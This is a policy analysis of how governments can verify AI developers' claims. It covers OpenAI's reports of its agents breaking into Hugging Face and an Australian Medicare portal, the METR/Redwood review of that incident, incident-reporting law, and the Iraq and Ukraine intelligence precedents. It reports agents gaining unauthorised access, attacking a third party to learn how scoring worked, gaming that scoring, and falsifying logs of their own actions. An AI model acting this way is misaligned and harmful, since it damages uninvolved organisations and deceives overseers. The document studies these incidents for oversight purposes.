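### Outside assessors who can see secrets

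The NSA currently helps write the test and decides which models exceed the threshold, so nobody outside the process checks its work. As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists memo proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and their staff already have clearances and secure facilities.

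The agencies would still write the benchmark. The developer would give one of these laboratories access to its model, and the laboratory would report in secret whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls below it or can't be classified as either, along with its methods and the limits of the test. The NSA director would still make the final decision, but would have to make it with the laboratory's written findings on file. The government already uses a similar arrangement to check the security of commercial cloud services.

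This would make it harder to alter a finding quietly, and AI companies couldn't influence the assessors by paying them. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds the laboratories named in the memo. They would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the government, and the memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". Foreign governments would gain little unless the US government also agreed to show them the reports.

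By the memo's estimate, the plan would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year. That is at least three times CAISSI's annual budget. According to the memo, CAISSI probably doesn't have enough staff to test models within the order's 30 days. But a larger budget could also fix that, and CAISSI has already shown that it can publish its work.

The memo's second proposal is cheaper and would make part of the process public. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after inviting comments, at a one-time cost of about $2.5 million. Without published criteria, according to the memo, officials could give a valuable commercial advantage to companies they already know. The memo's example is a government cybersecurity partnership from 2021 that never published clear criteria for joining and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud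 and security firms.

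## Company reports of their own AI incidents, and the outside reviews

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI admitted that some of its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The admission was against OpenAI's own interest, so governments had good reason to believe it. But OpenAI also made claims that helped its case, such as how little harm the agents had done, and officials needed other reasons to believe those.

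### Who reported the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked its infrastructure, five days before OpenAI publicly reported its own agents' probable role. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to look at their own agents, and on 20 July they concluded that the agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. People familiar with the investigation said that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat was over and the FBI already knew about it (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

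This admission therefore harmed OpenAI less than it seems. Investigators might have traced the attack to the company anyway, and a company that expects to be found out usually does better to confess first. But the admission was also much easier to check because Hugging Face, the victim, had published its own technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did, with code and records from its systems. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own.

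OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, contained more damaging admissions, because outsiders had little chance of learning about these events otherwise. In May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test of the models' hacking skills, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system, and took it offline. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face began the next day.

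OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A company trying only to look good would probably have left them out. But only OpenAI has searched its records for missed warnings, so an official can be more confident that it missed these than that there were no others.

### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine part of the incident. METR tests what frontier models can do, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. According to the copy on METR's website, Greenblatt was under contract to METR for the work, so the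 findings come from one team rather than two groups working separately.

OpenAI set the dates the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question suited the company, because a yes would put some of the blame on the test. The answer was yes, because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked hard for ways to cheat.

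The agreement didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how the company had investigated the break-in or whether the planned fixes were any good. METR had earlier said that a full investigation should look for the root causes and ask whether the developer's fixes would address them, though it acknowledged that this could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A regulator would probably want those answers most. The public still has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings of May and June, because the team didn't see the company's report before publication and checking it wasn't part of the job.

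### What the reviewers could see

OpenAI initially gave the reviewers two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had spent six days there and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the text in which the models reason before they act. They also spoke in some depth with nine of OpenAI's researchers, but they couldn't run the model that did most of the hacking or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

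Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is better evidence than an assurance from the company, although OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

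The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the reviewers could only spot-check. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. OpenAI supplied both the model and the data, so the review's errors aren't independent of those in OpenAI's own report.

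OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. The reviewers had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version for the company, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and they had to paraphrase others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after the company commented on drafts. In return, they could describe the terms of the deal, and they put a statement at the top saying that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gives readers some assurance, because the reviewers could have said there if they thought OpenAI had hidden something important.

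### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts differ most clearly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve their test, and says the agents expected to find solutions there. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass off those answers as honestly earned.

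Some agents may have had both aims, but a government would worry more about the second, because it means the agents were trying to deceive a system they thought was checking on them. The reviewers also found that about 7% of the agents had falsified some records of their own actions. The cases they found were small and obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scoring system, not people. The reviewers admit they might have missed better forgeries.

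The outside review also partly fills two gaps in the company's account. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' reasoning, and the review quotes a good deal of it. Forlini noticed that OpenAI hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents. The reviewers don't print them in full either, but they say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended method. This makes it harder to argue that the agents misunderstood the task.

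The review gave officials information they couldn't have got from OpenAI alone, even though OpenAI chose the reviewers and could edit the result. Embarrassing findings from reviewers working under these terms are probably true. The review is much less useful as reassurance, because a lack of findings may only mean that the reviewers weren't allowed to examine the question.

### The reviewers' independence

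Some readers thought the terms were unacceptable. One, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the discussion site LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States, and to control what they publish. The reader argued that if companies won't offer this, the law should require it after serious incidents.

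The report answers part of this criticism. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming, that bringing outsiders in early is valuable, and that the exercise sets an excellent precedent. They have a point, because without OpenAI's consent they would have had no transcripts.

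The reviewers are also unusually frank about the pressure they were under. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages it affected, or by how much. As long as the company decides who gets in, this pressure remains even if the evaluator takes no fee or has a foundation grant. To avoid it, an evaluator would need an independent income and a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

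### The Medicare case

In Australia, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the incident until the company reported it. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI found the incident while searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from emails and text messages that the government later released, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

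| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency | 88 |
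| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI caused the longest delays. It took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it, and it sent the report to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. But the government also took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

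Australian officials could check some of what OpenAI told them. Services Australia's testers confirmed that the weakness was real, and its security staff went through the logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described. Before the staff had finished, a briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, described the impact as low. It also used much the same words as the email to say there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. That sentence gave no source for the finding, so a minister could easily have mistaken the company's reassurance for the agency's own conclusion.

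The government also wanted some control over the disclosure. Gallagher's office worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's security chief said he would seek an agreement that the company wouldn't publish without mutual consent. A staff member in Gallagher's office also suggested telling the AI Safety Institute, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

### What Australian officials said about depending on the company

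Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it informed the government was also unacceptable (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). He didn't accuse the company of lying about what the agent did. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor, which was close to OpenAI's own account.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began with an apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and that it had learned to report even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. This makes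 the Medicare admission more impressive than the one about Hugging Face, because OpenAI might well have been able to keep the Medicare breach secret.

OpenAI had also paid to look for its own failures. It told Australians that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, which covered about 50,000 terabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If the company's own figures are roughly right, no government could have done the search for it, even with full access to the data.

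Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, "and we have looked". How much this should reassure officials depends on how thorough the search was. For illustration, if the chance of such an incident was 20% before the search, finding nothing would lower it to about 2% if the search would have caught 90% of incidents, but only to about 15% if it would have caught 30%. Orr's statement does not show how many incidents the search would have caught, so officials would have to examine the search itself.

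### What Australia did next

Australia's parliament used its own powers to get more information. A Senate inquiry asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to appear in person (Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026)). Altman also declined to attend the October hearing, held by a different committee, and sent Kwon instead. In November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, Gallagher released almost 100 pages of messages about the incident, which revealed how slowly the news had moved through the government.

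The government's own review was less open. Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and published them on 10 November, but did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The prime minister's department ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, which had taken a day and a half to notice the email. The government was investigating its own response, so it had much the same conflict of interest as a company investigating its own agents.

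The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is also softer than some headlines suggested. However, Albanese plans an AI safety regulator that would evaluate models independently and could impose large fines, with legislation due in 2027 (Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*). According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to do so.

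### How a legal duty changes what officials have to believe

When reporting is voluntary, a company that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may have kept quiet about them. A legal duty to report, with real penalties, makes concealment less likely, so officials can be more confident that a company with no reports had no incidents. It also makes an admission weaker evidence of the company's honesty, because the law required it.

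A duty to report doesn't help with incidents the company hasn't found. If Australia had required notice within three days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to give notice by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery could even give a company a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law also requires it to keep records and search them.

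Heavy penalties could have the same effect, which is an argument for being more lenient with companies that come forward. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, says that companies that report in time can expect some protection under the Australian plan. It also says that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. If so, OpenAI's admission had caused it a good deal of embarrassment by then but hadn't led to a prosecution.

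The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request or giving a misleading answer. Officials still have to rely on the company for most of the facts, but the threat of a fine gives the company a reason to report them accurately.

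The Act's definition of a serious incident is fairly narrow, though. It covers events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident in which an agent reads aggregate health statistics without permission may not meet any of these tests, so if the Medicare case had happened in Europe, its disclosure might still have depended on the company's goodwill.

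The voluntary safety accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for external auditors. The table compares the accord with the Hugging Face review and the European law.

| Arrangement | Can the company refuse? | Who picks the outside assessor? | Who decides what the public sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face review | Yes | OpenAI | The reviewers, after OpenAI's redactions |
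| White House accord | Yes | The company | The published milestones don't say |
| EU AI Act | Only at the risk of a fine | The Commission | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

Under the accord, an auditor would depend on the company for its fee as well as for access, so it would be less independent than METR was in that respect. A company could also replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. As one remedy, a public body could approve auditors and assign them to companies, and a levy on the whole industry could pay their fees.

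## Intelligence used to persuade other governments: Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

Australian officials could check part of OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach against their own logs, but a government that hears an ally's secret intelligence about a third country often has no comparable evidence to check it against. There are few known cases of one government using such intelligence to persuade another about AI, and most are too recent to have produced inquiries or memoirs. Two earlier American attempts on other subjects are far better documented. The United States wrongly claimed publicly in 2003 that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and from late 2021 it correctly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine.

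### Powell's case against Iraq

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case that Iraq had failed to disarm to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He told ministers that "solid sources" backed every statement he made, according to ReliefWeb's *Powell presents US case to Security Council of Iraq's failure to disarm*. But he added, "I cannot tell you everything that we know" (Rhem, 2003, *Powell at U.N*).

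The United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003) is the fullest summary of the meeting. Powell played recordings of Iraqi officers who seemed to be discussing what to hide from UN inspectors. He said Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons. He said this information came partly from an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one of them, and that other sources had corroborated the engineer's account. He also said most American experts thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium for bombs.

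Ministers could see Powell's satellite photographs, but they needed his analysts to interpret them. He pointed to extra security and a decontamination vehicle at a depot called Taji as signs of chemical weapons. A later photograph showed neither, and he took this to mean that Iraq had removed the weapons before the inspectors arrived.

### Which governments accepted it

| Government | What its minister said about the evidence | What it wanted next |
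|---|---|---|
| Britain | It was "powerful and authoritative" | A decision soon, because Iraq had already failed its last chance |
| Spain | It showed that Iraq was deceiving the world | Disarmament without delay, or serious consequences |
| Bulgaria | It was "compelling" | Iraqi compliance by 14 February, or action by the Council |
| Angola | It was "compelling" | More inspections |
| France | It raised questions worth exploring | Two or three times as many inspectors, who would assess the evidence |
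| Russia | It needed serious study | Immediate handover to the inspectors |
| China | It could increase transparency | Handover to the inspectors |
| Germany | It could help to settle open questions | Handover to the inspectors |

Syria, Cameroon and Guinea also wanted the material verified, while Chile, Mexico and Pakistan wanted inspections to continue. Most of the Council therefore treated Powell's evidence as a lead for the inspectors to follow up, without accepting it as proof or calling it false.

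Their answers are weak evidence that the presentation changed anyone's mind. The leaders of Britain and Spain had signed an open letter supporting Washington six days earlier, and Germany's chancellor had already ruled out voting for a war. A government could also believe that Iraq was lying and still oppose an invasion. France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, asked how far the threat justified the use of force. Cirincione (2003) wrote that day, in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, that most nations had heard no new evidence of an urgent danger. Three days later, Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told the US defence secretary at a conference in Munich, "I am not convinced."

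### What the inspectors could check

Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, replied in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*. He reported more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. His teams had found no banned weapons apart from a few empty chemical munitions. But Iraq had not accounted for about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and Blix refused to conclude either that it existed or that it didn't.

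Blix disputed Powell's account of the depot, saying that the two photographs were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. He also had no convincing evidence that Iraq had known about any inspection in advance. However, the inspectors' work supported Powell on missiles. Experts from several countries agreed unanimously that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed.

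The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, investigated the nuclear claims. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, which IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei presented on 7 March, covers 218 inspections at 141 sites. The agency had studied design documents, purchase records and minutes of meetings about the aluminium tubes, and interviewed the Iraqis involved. It concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

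The agency also examined documents that seemed to show that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. Powell had left this claim out of his speech, but the British government had emphasized it in a published dossier. The IAEA's staff compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. They found that the documents were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed.

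Some of the mistakes were crude. Sources told CNN (2003) that one letter carried a "childlike" version of the president's signature. Another, dated October 2000, was on the notepaper of a 1980s military government and bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier.

Four days after ElBaradei spoke, CIA analysts wrote in a secret note, since declassified, that they didn't dispute his conclusion. According to the note, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a foreign government had supplied the papers, and the United States had expressed concern about them when it passed them to the IAEA in February. The IAEA had therefore needed about a month to settle a question that governments had left unsettled for much longer. It could do so because it had the documents and genuine ones to compare them with. The mobile factories were much harder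 to check because the inspectors had no address and no access to the witness. The invasion began on 20 March, before the inspections were finished.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the main judgments in the American assessment of October 2002, on which much of the case for war rested, either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The assessment's judgment on missiles was reasonable. Analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had lied to inspectors for years, but they wrote that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons when they only thought it did.

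Most of the reporting on mobile biological factories came from one informant, code-named Curve Ball, and American agencies never had direct access to him. The day before Powell spoke, an official on loan to the CIA emailed a manager there to object to using this material. He added that the agencies had already judged another of the four sources to be a fabricator. The manager replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". The manager later told the committee that he had known no more about war plans than any newspaper reader and had wanted to calm a friend down. Nobody passed the objection to Powell, so he vouched for his sources without knowing how weak one of them was.

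The agencies also gave too little weight to the inspectors. Before 1998, much of what they knew about Iraq's weapons came from UN inspections. When new inspections found nothing in late 2002, many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception, and the CIA rejected the IAEA's finding on the tubes.

Discounting the inspectors' findings could be reasonable because, as with Anthropic's search for incidents in Australia, finding nothing means little if the search was poor. An analyst who was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought inspectors would miss them nine times in ten, should have lowered his estimate only to 89% after they found nothing. If he thought they would miss them three times in ten, he should have lowered it to 73%. The CIA was at fault for assuming, without checking, that the inspectors would miss weapons, and for dismissing informants who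 denied that Iraq had weapons as lying or ignorant.

Several countries' agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Their errors weren't independent, because they shared informants, history and assumptions, but their agreement must have looked like strong corroboration. An American official told the committee that outside reviewers of the 2002 assessment would have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

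The WMD Commission (2005), which President Bush had appointed, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments on these weapons. It found no sign that they had distorted the evidence, and concluded that they had told the president what they believed. The Senate committee likewise found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. But a later Senate inquiry found that some of the administration's false statements had no basis in the agencies' judgments, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

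Britain's Iraq Inquiry also recorded Blix's doubts about Powell's evidence. Its chairman, John Chilcot, said in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. A foreign minister listening in 2003 could not tell how much of that certainty came from the analysts rather than the politicians.

### Ukraine, with Iraq in mind

American officials knew about this damage to their credibility when they warned of a Russian invasion. This account comes mainly from *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024), which is based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, most of whom had reason to describe the effort as a success.

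In mid-October 2021, security chiefs told President Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow to confront President Putin, and his team then briefed European allies, who were doubtful. A senior American intelligence official recalled the French and Germans, among others, saying that Washington always overreacted and that Russia had "too much to lose". Biden told his staff to share more intelligence.

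The White House put together evidence that others could partly check. Staff found commercial satellite photographs of the same Russian troops that American spy satellites had seen. They added public information and declassified details from the October briefing, and gave it all to the *Washington Post*, which published it on 3 December. Any government or newspaper could buy similar photographs, so nobody had to trust the CIA to believe that the troops were there. Using commercial photographs also kept the capabilities of the spy satellites secret.

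But the photographs couldn't show what Putin intended to do with the troops. On 3 February 2022 American officials announced that Russia was planning to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine and film fake victims, as a pretext for war. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, could only repeat the allegation. An explosion followed in Donetsk on 18 February, and separatist leaders called for Russian help, but the warning had already made the pretext less useful.

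Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Germany's intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. In March, Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be so damaging to Russia that it would choose another option. Burkhard's account suggests that the French had mainly disagreed with Washington about whether Putin would accept that damage, so more photographs of Russian tanks wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

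The US correctly forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but that doesn't prove that releasing the intelligence persuaded many governments beforehand. White House spokesman John Kirby said the release had delayed the invasion by at least a week, which outsiders can't easily check. Still, other governments had some reason to take the warning seriously, because the US had publicly predicted an invasion within weeks and would soon be embarrassed if none came. In Iraq, by contrast, it took an invasion to show that the alleged weapons of mass destruction didn't exist.

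The White House also learned from Iraq to release only judgments in which analysts had high confidence, and agency staff had the final say on the wording. Later disclosures have had mixed results. In September 2023 the United States revealed a Serbian military build-up on the border with Kosovo. European countries put pressure on Serbia, Britain sent more troops to Kosovo, and the Serbian forces withdrew within days. But months of disclosures did not stop North Korea from arming Russia.

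### The disclosure dilemma

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) describes the kind of choice the White House faced in 2021. A government that has evidence of another's wrongdoing often wants to reveal it, but the target may then work out where the evidence came from and change its codes, hide its equipment or arrest an informant. If the government keeps quiet, it protects its source but can't use the evidence to persuade others.

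Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can help if it can keep secrets. A government gives the body evidence in confidence, the body analyses it and acts on it, and the rest of the world has to trust only the body. Blix, for example, said that a tip from an intelligence agency led his inspectors to a private house, where they found documents on enriching uranium with lasers. The inspectors could then describe what they had found without revealing the source of the tip.

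To test the idea, Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that governments had disclosed to the IAEA and studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting secrets, its members shared more intelligence and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The link with sharing is easier to believe than the link with fewer undeclared facilities. Undeclared facilities are hard to count because governments hide them. The agency also strengthened its handling of intelligence in the years after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Cold War had just ended and its inspection rules were becoming stricter, so several changes could have reduced the number of these facilities.

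However, a government that chooses which secrets to share with inspectors can steer them towards its rivals and away from its friends. The secrecy also conflicts with the openness people expect of an international body. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees risks for both the agencies and the inspectors, but considers sharing intelligence critical for verifying arms control.

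A trusted body can protect a source and check a claim, but Iraq also shows that it can't make a powerful government accept the answer. Before the war, an international body with excellent access examined the Niger documents and the tubes and reached correct conclusions about both. The United States accepted its conclusion about the documents but rejected the one about the tubes, and neither stopped the invasion.

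Governments sometimes keep quiet about violations for a reason other than protecting their sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other countries learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened. An agency that found a rival breaking an AI agreement might therefore say nothing in public, and its allies would be wrong to take its silence as a sign of compliance.

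### Which AI claims another government can check

The lessons of Iraq and Ukraine apply to AI unevenly, because some intelligence claims about AI are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | Closest parallel | How another government could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A model can carry out a cyberattack | Aluminium tubes | Run its own tests, if it has access to the model |
| A country is building a huge data centre | Russian troop movements | Buy satellite photographs, and look at power supplies and equipment orders |
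| A leaked contract proves a secret chip purchase | Niger documents | Compare the contract with genuine ones, and question both companies |
| A rival has a secret and dangerous model | Mobile weapons factories | Hardly at all, without its own informants or an inspection |
| A rival plans to use AI in an attack | Russia's decision to invade | Judge the rival's motives, then wait |

A model is in one way easier to check than the tubes were, because a sceptical government can run an open model on its own computers, whoever made the original claim. It could lose access to a closed model, as happened with Fable 5. If a claim can be settled only by inspecting an AI laboratory, no international body can enter to do that the way the IAEA's inspectors entered Iraqi factories.

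Satellite photographs can show how large a data centre is, but not what its owner trains there. Most large data centres also have ordinary commercial uses, as did much of the equipment Iraq was buying. American analysts assumed such equipment was for weapons unless something proved otherwise. Analysts who expect a rival to be racing towards dangerous AI could easily make the same mistake with chip orders. Outsiders can check only part of the American accusations against Chinese developers, because they can test a released model but can't easily establish what happened inside the company that made it.

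### How much intelligence agencies know about AI

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said American intelligence agencies were "caught off guard" when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model in January 2025. He also said they were doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress in AI and had little access to its technology companies (*How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, Hindustan Times, July 2025).

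Warner's committee oversees the intelligence agencies, so he sees secret reports that outside critics don't. But he didn't list what the agencies had missed, and a politician who wants them to collect more has a reason to stress their failures. DeepSeek had also published a detailed paper on an earlier model in December 2024. If the agencies were surprised, it was probably partly because too few people were reading public research, and a university could have done that reading for them.

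By mid-2025 every American intelligence agency was using commercial AI models, according to the same article. Using a model gives analysts some sense of its strengths and errors. However, many agencies insisted on building their own software around the models, so they were often using much older versions than the public had. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national-security partnerships, complained that adoption was too slow, though OpenAI would gain from faster adoption. Richard Carter of Britain's Alan Turing Institute thought the engineers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, were healthily cautious.

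Some of the agencies' work on AI risk is public. In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies issued guidance with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand on protecting the data used in AI systems. Readers can judge such advice by its reasoning, without relying on secret evidence.

The agencies' forecasts require more trust, but they can be checked against later events. Also in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027*. It judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyberattacks more effective, but that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Just over a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction.

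The forecast could still have been a good one, because "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% on the British agencies' standard scale, and people can disagree about whether the attack was advanced enough to count. The centre used a defined term and gave a date, so a foreign government can compare its forecasts with events and learn how far to rely on the next one. The American assessment of Iraq stated that the country "has" weapons, which gave readers no such help.

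A judgment about a rival's intentions takes longer to test. American agencies wrote in their March 2025 annual threat assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China has published plans to lead the world in AI by that year, so much of this judgment doesn't depend on secret evidence. But if China falls short in 2030, that won't show whether the agencies misread its strategy or the strategy failed.

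## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

A government that can't check an ally's secret assessment or a company's own tests may prefer a public summary of the evidence by scientists from many countries. Two such summaries now cover AI. The International AI Safety Report first appeared in January 2025, and a UN panel of 40 experts published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both reports summarise existing research and include no model tests of their own.

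### How the Safety Report is made

At Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, world leaders asked for a shared assessment of the evidence. The second edition of that assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February and explains how it was produced. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a briefing of the same title by the think tank BISI.

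More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The published list includes Britain, China, the EU and India, but not the United States. The advisers give technical comments on a draft, while about 30 writers, mostly from universities and research groups, decide what the report includes. Bengio has final responsibility. Staff from UK AISI and from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, run the secretariat.

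Eighteen companies and other industry bodies also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider such comments and adopt those they think appropriate, so a company can argue against a sentence but can't remove it. The writers have this freedom partly because they work mainly from public material. In METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI could remove non-public information.

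The report doesn't recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for governments to take part, since China and the EU can both nominate advisers without accepting each other's views on regulation. But the choice of subjects can still influence policy. After consultation, the 2026 edition was limited to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and it dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered. A minister who read only the second edition would therefore see a different list of problems from one who read only the first.

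### A disputed finding about biological weapons

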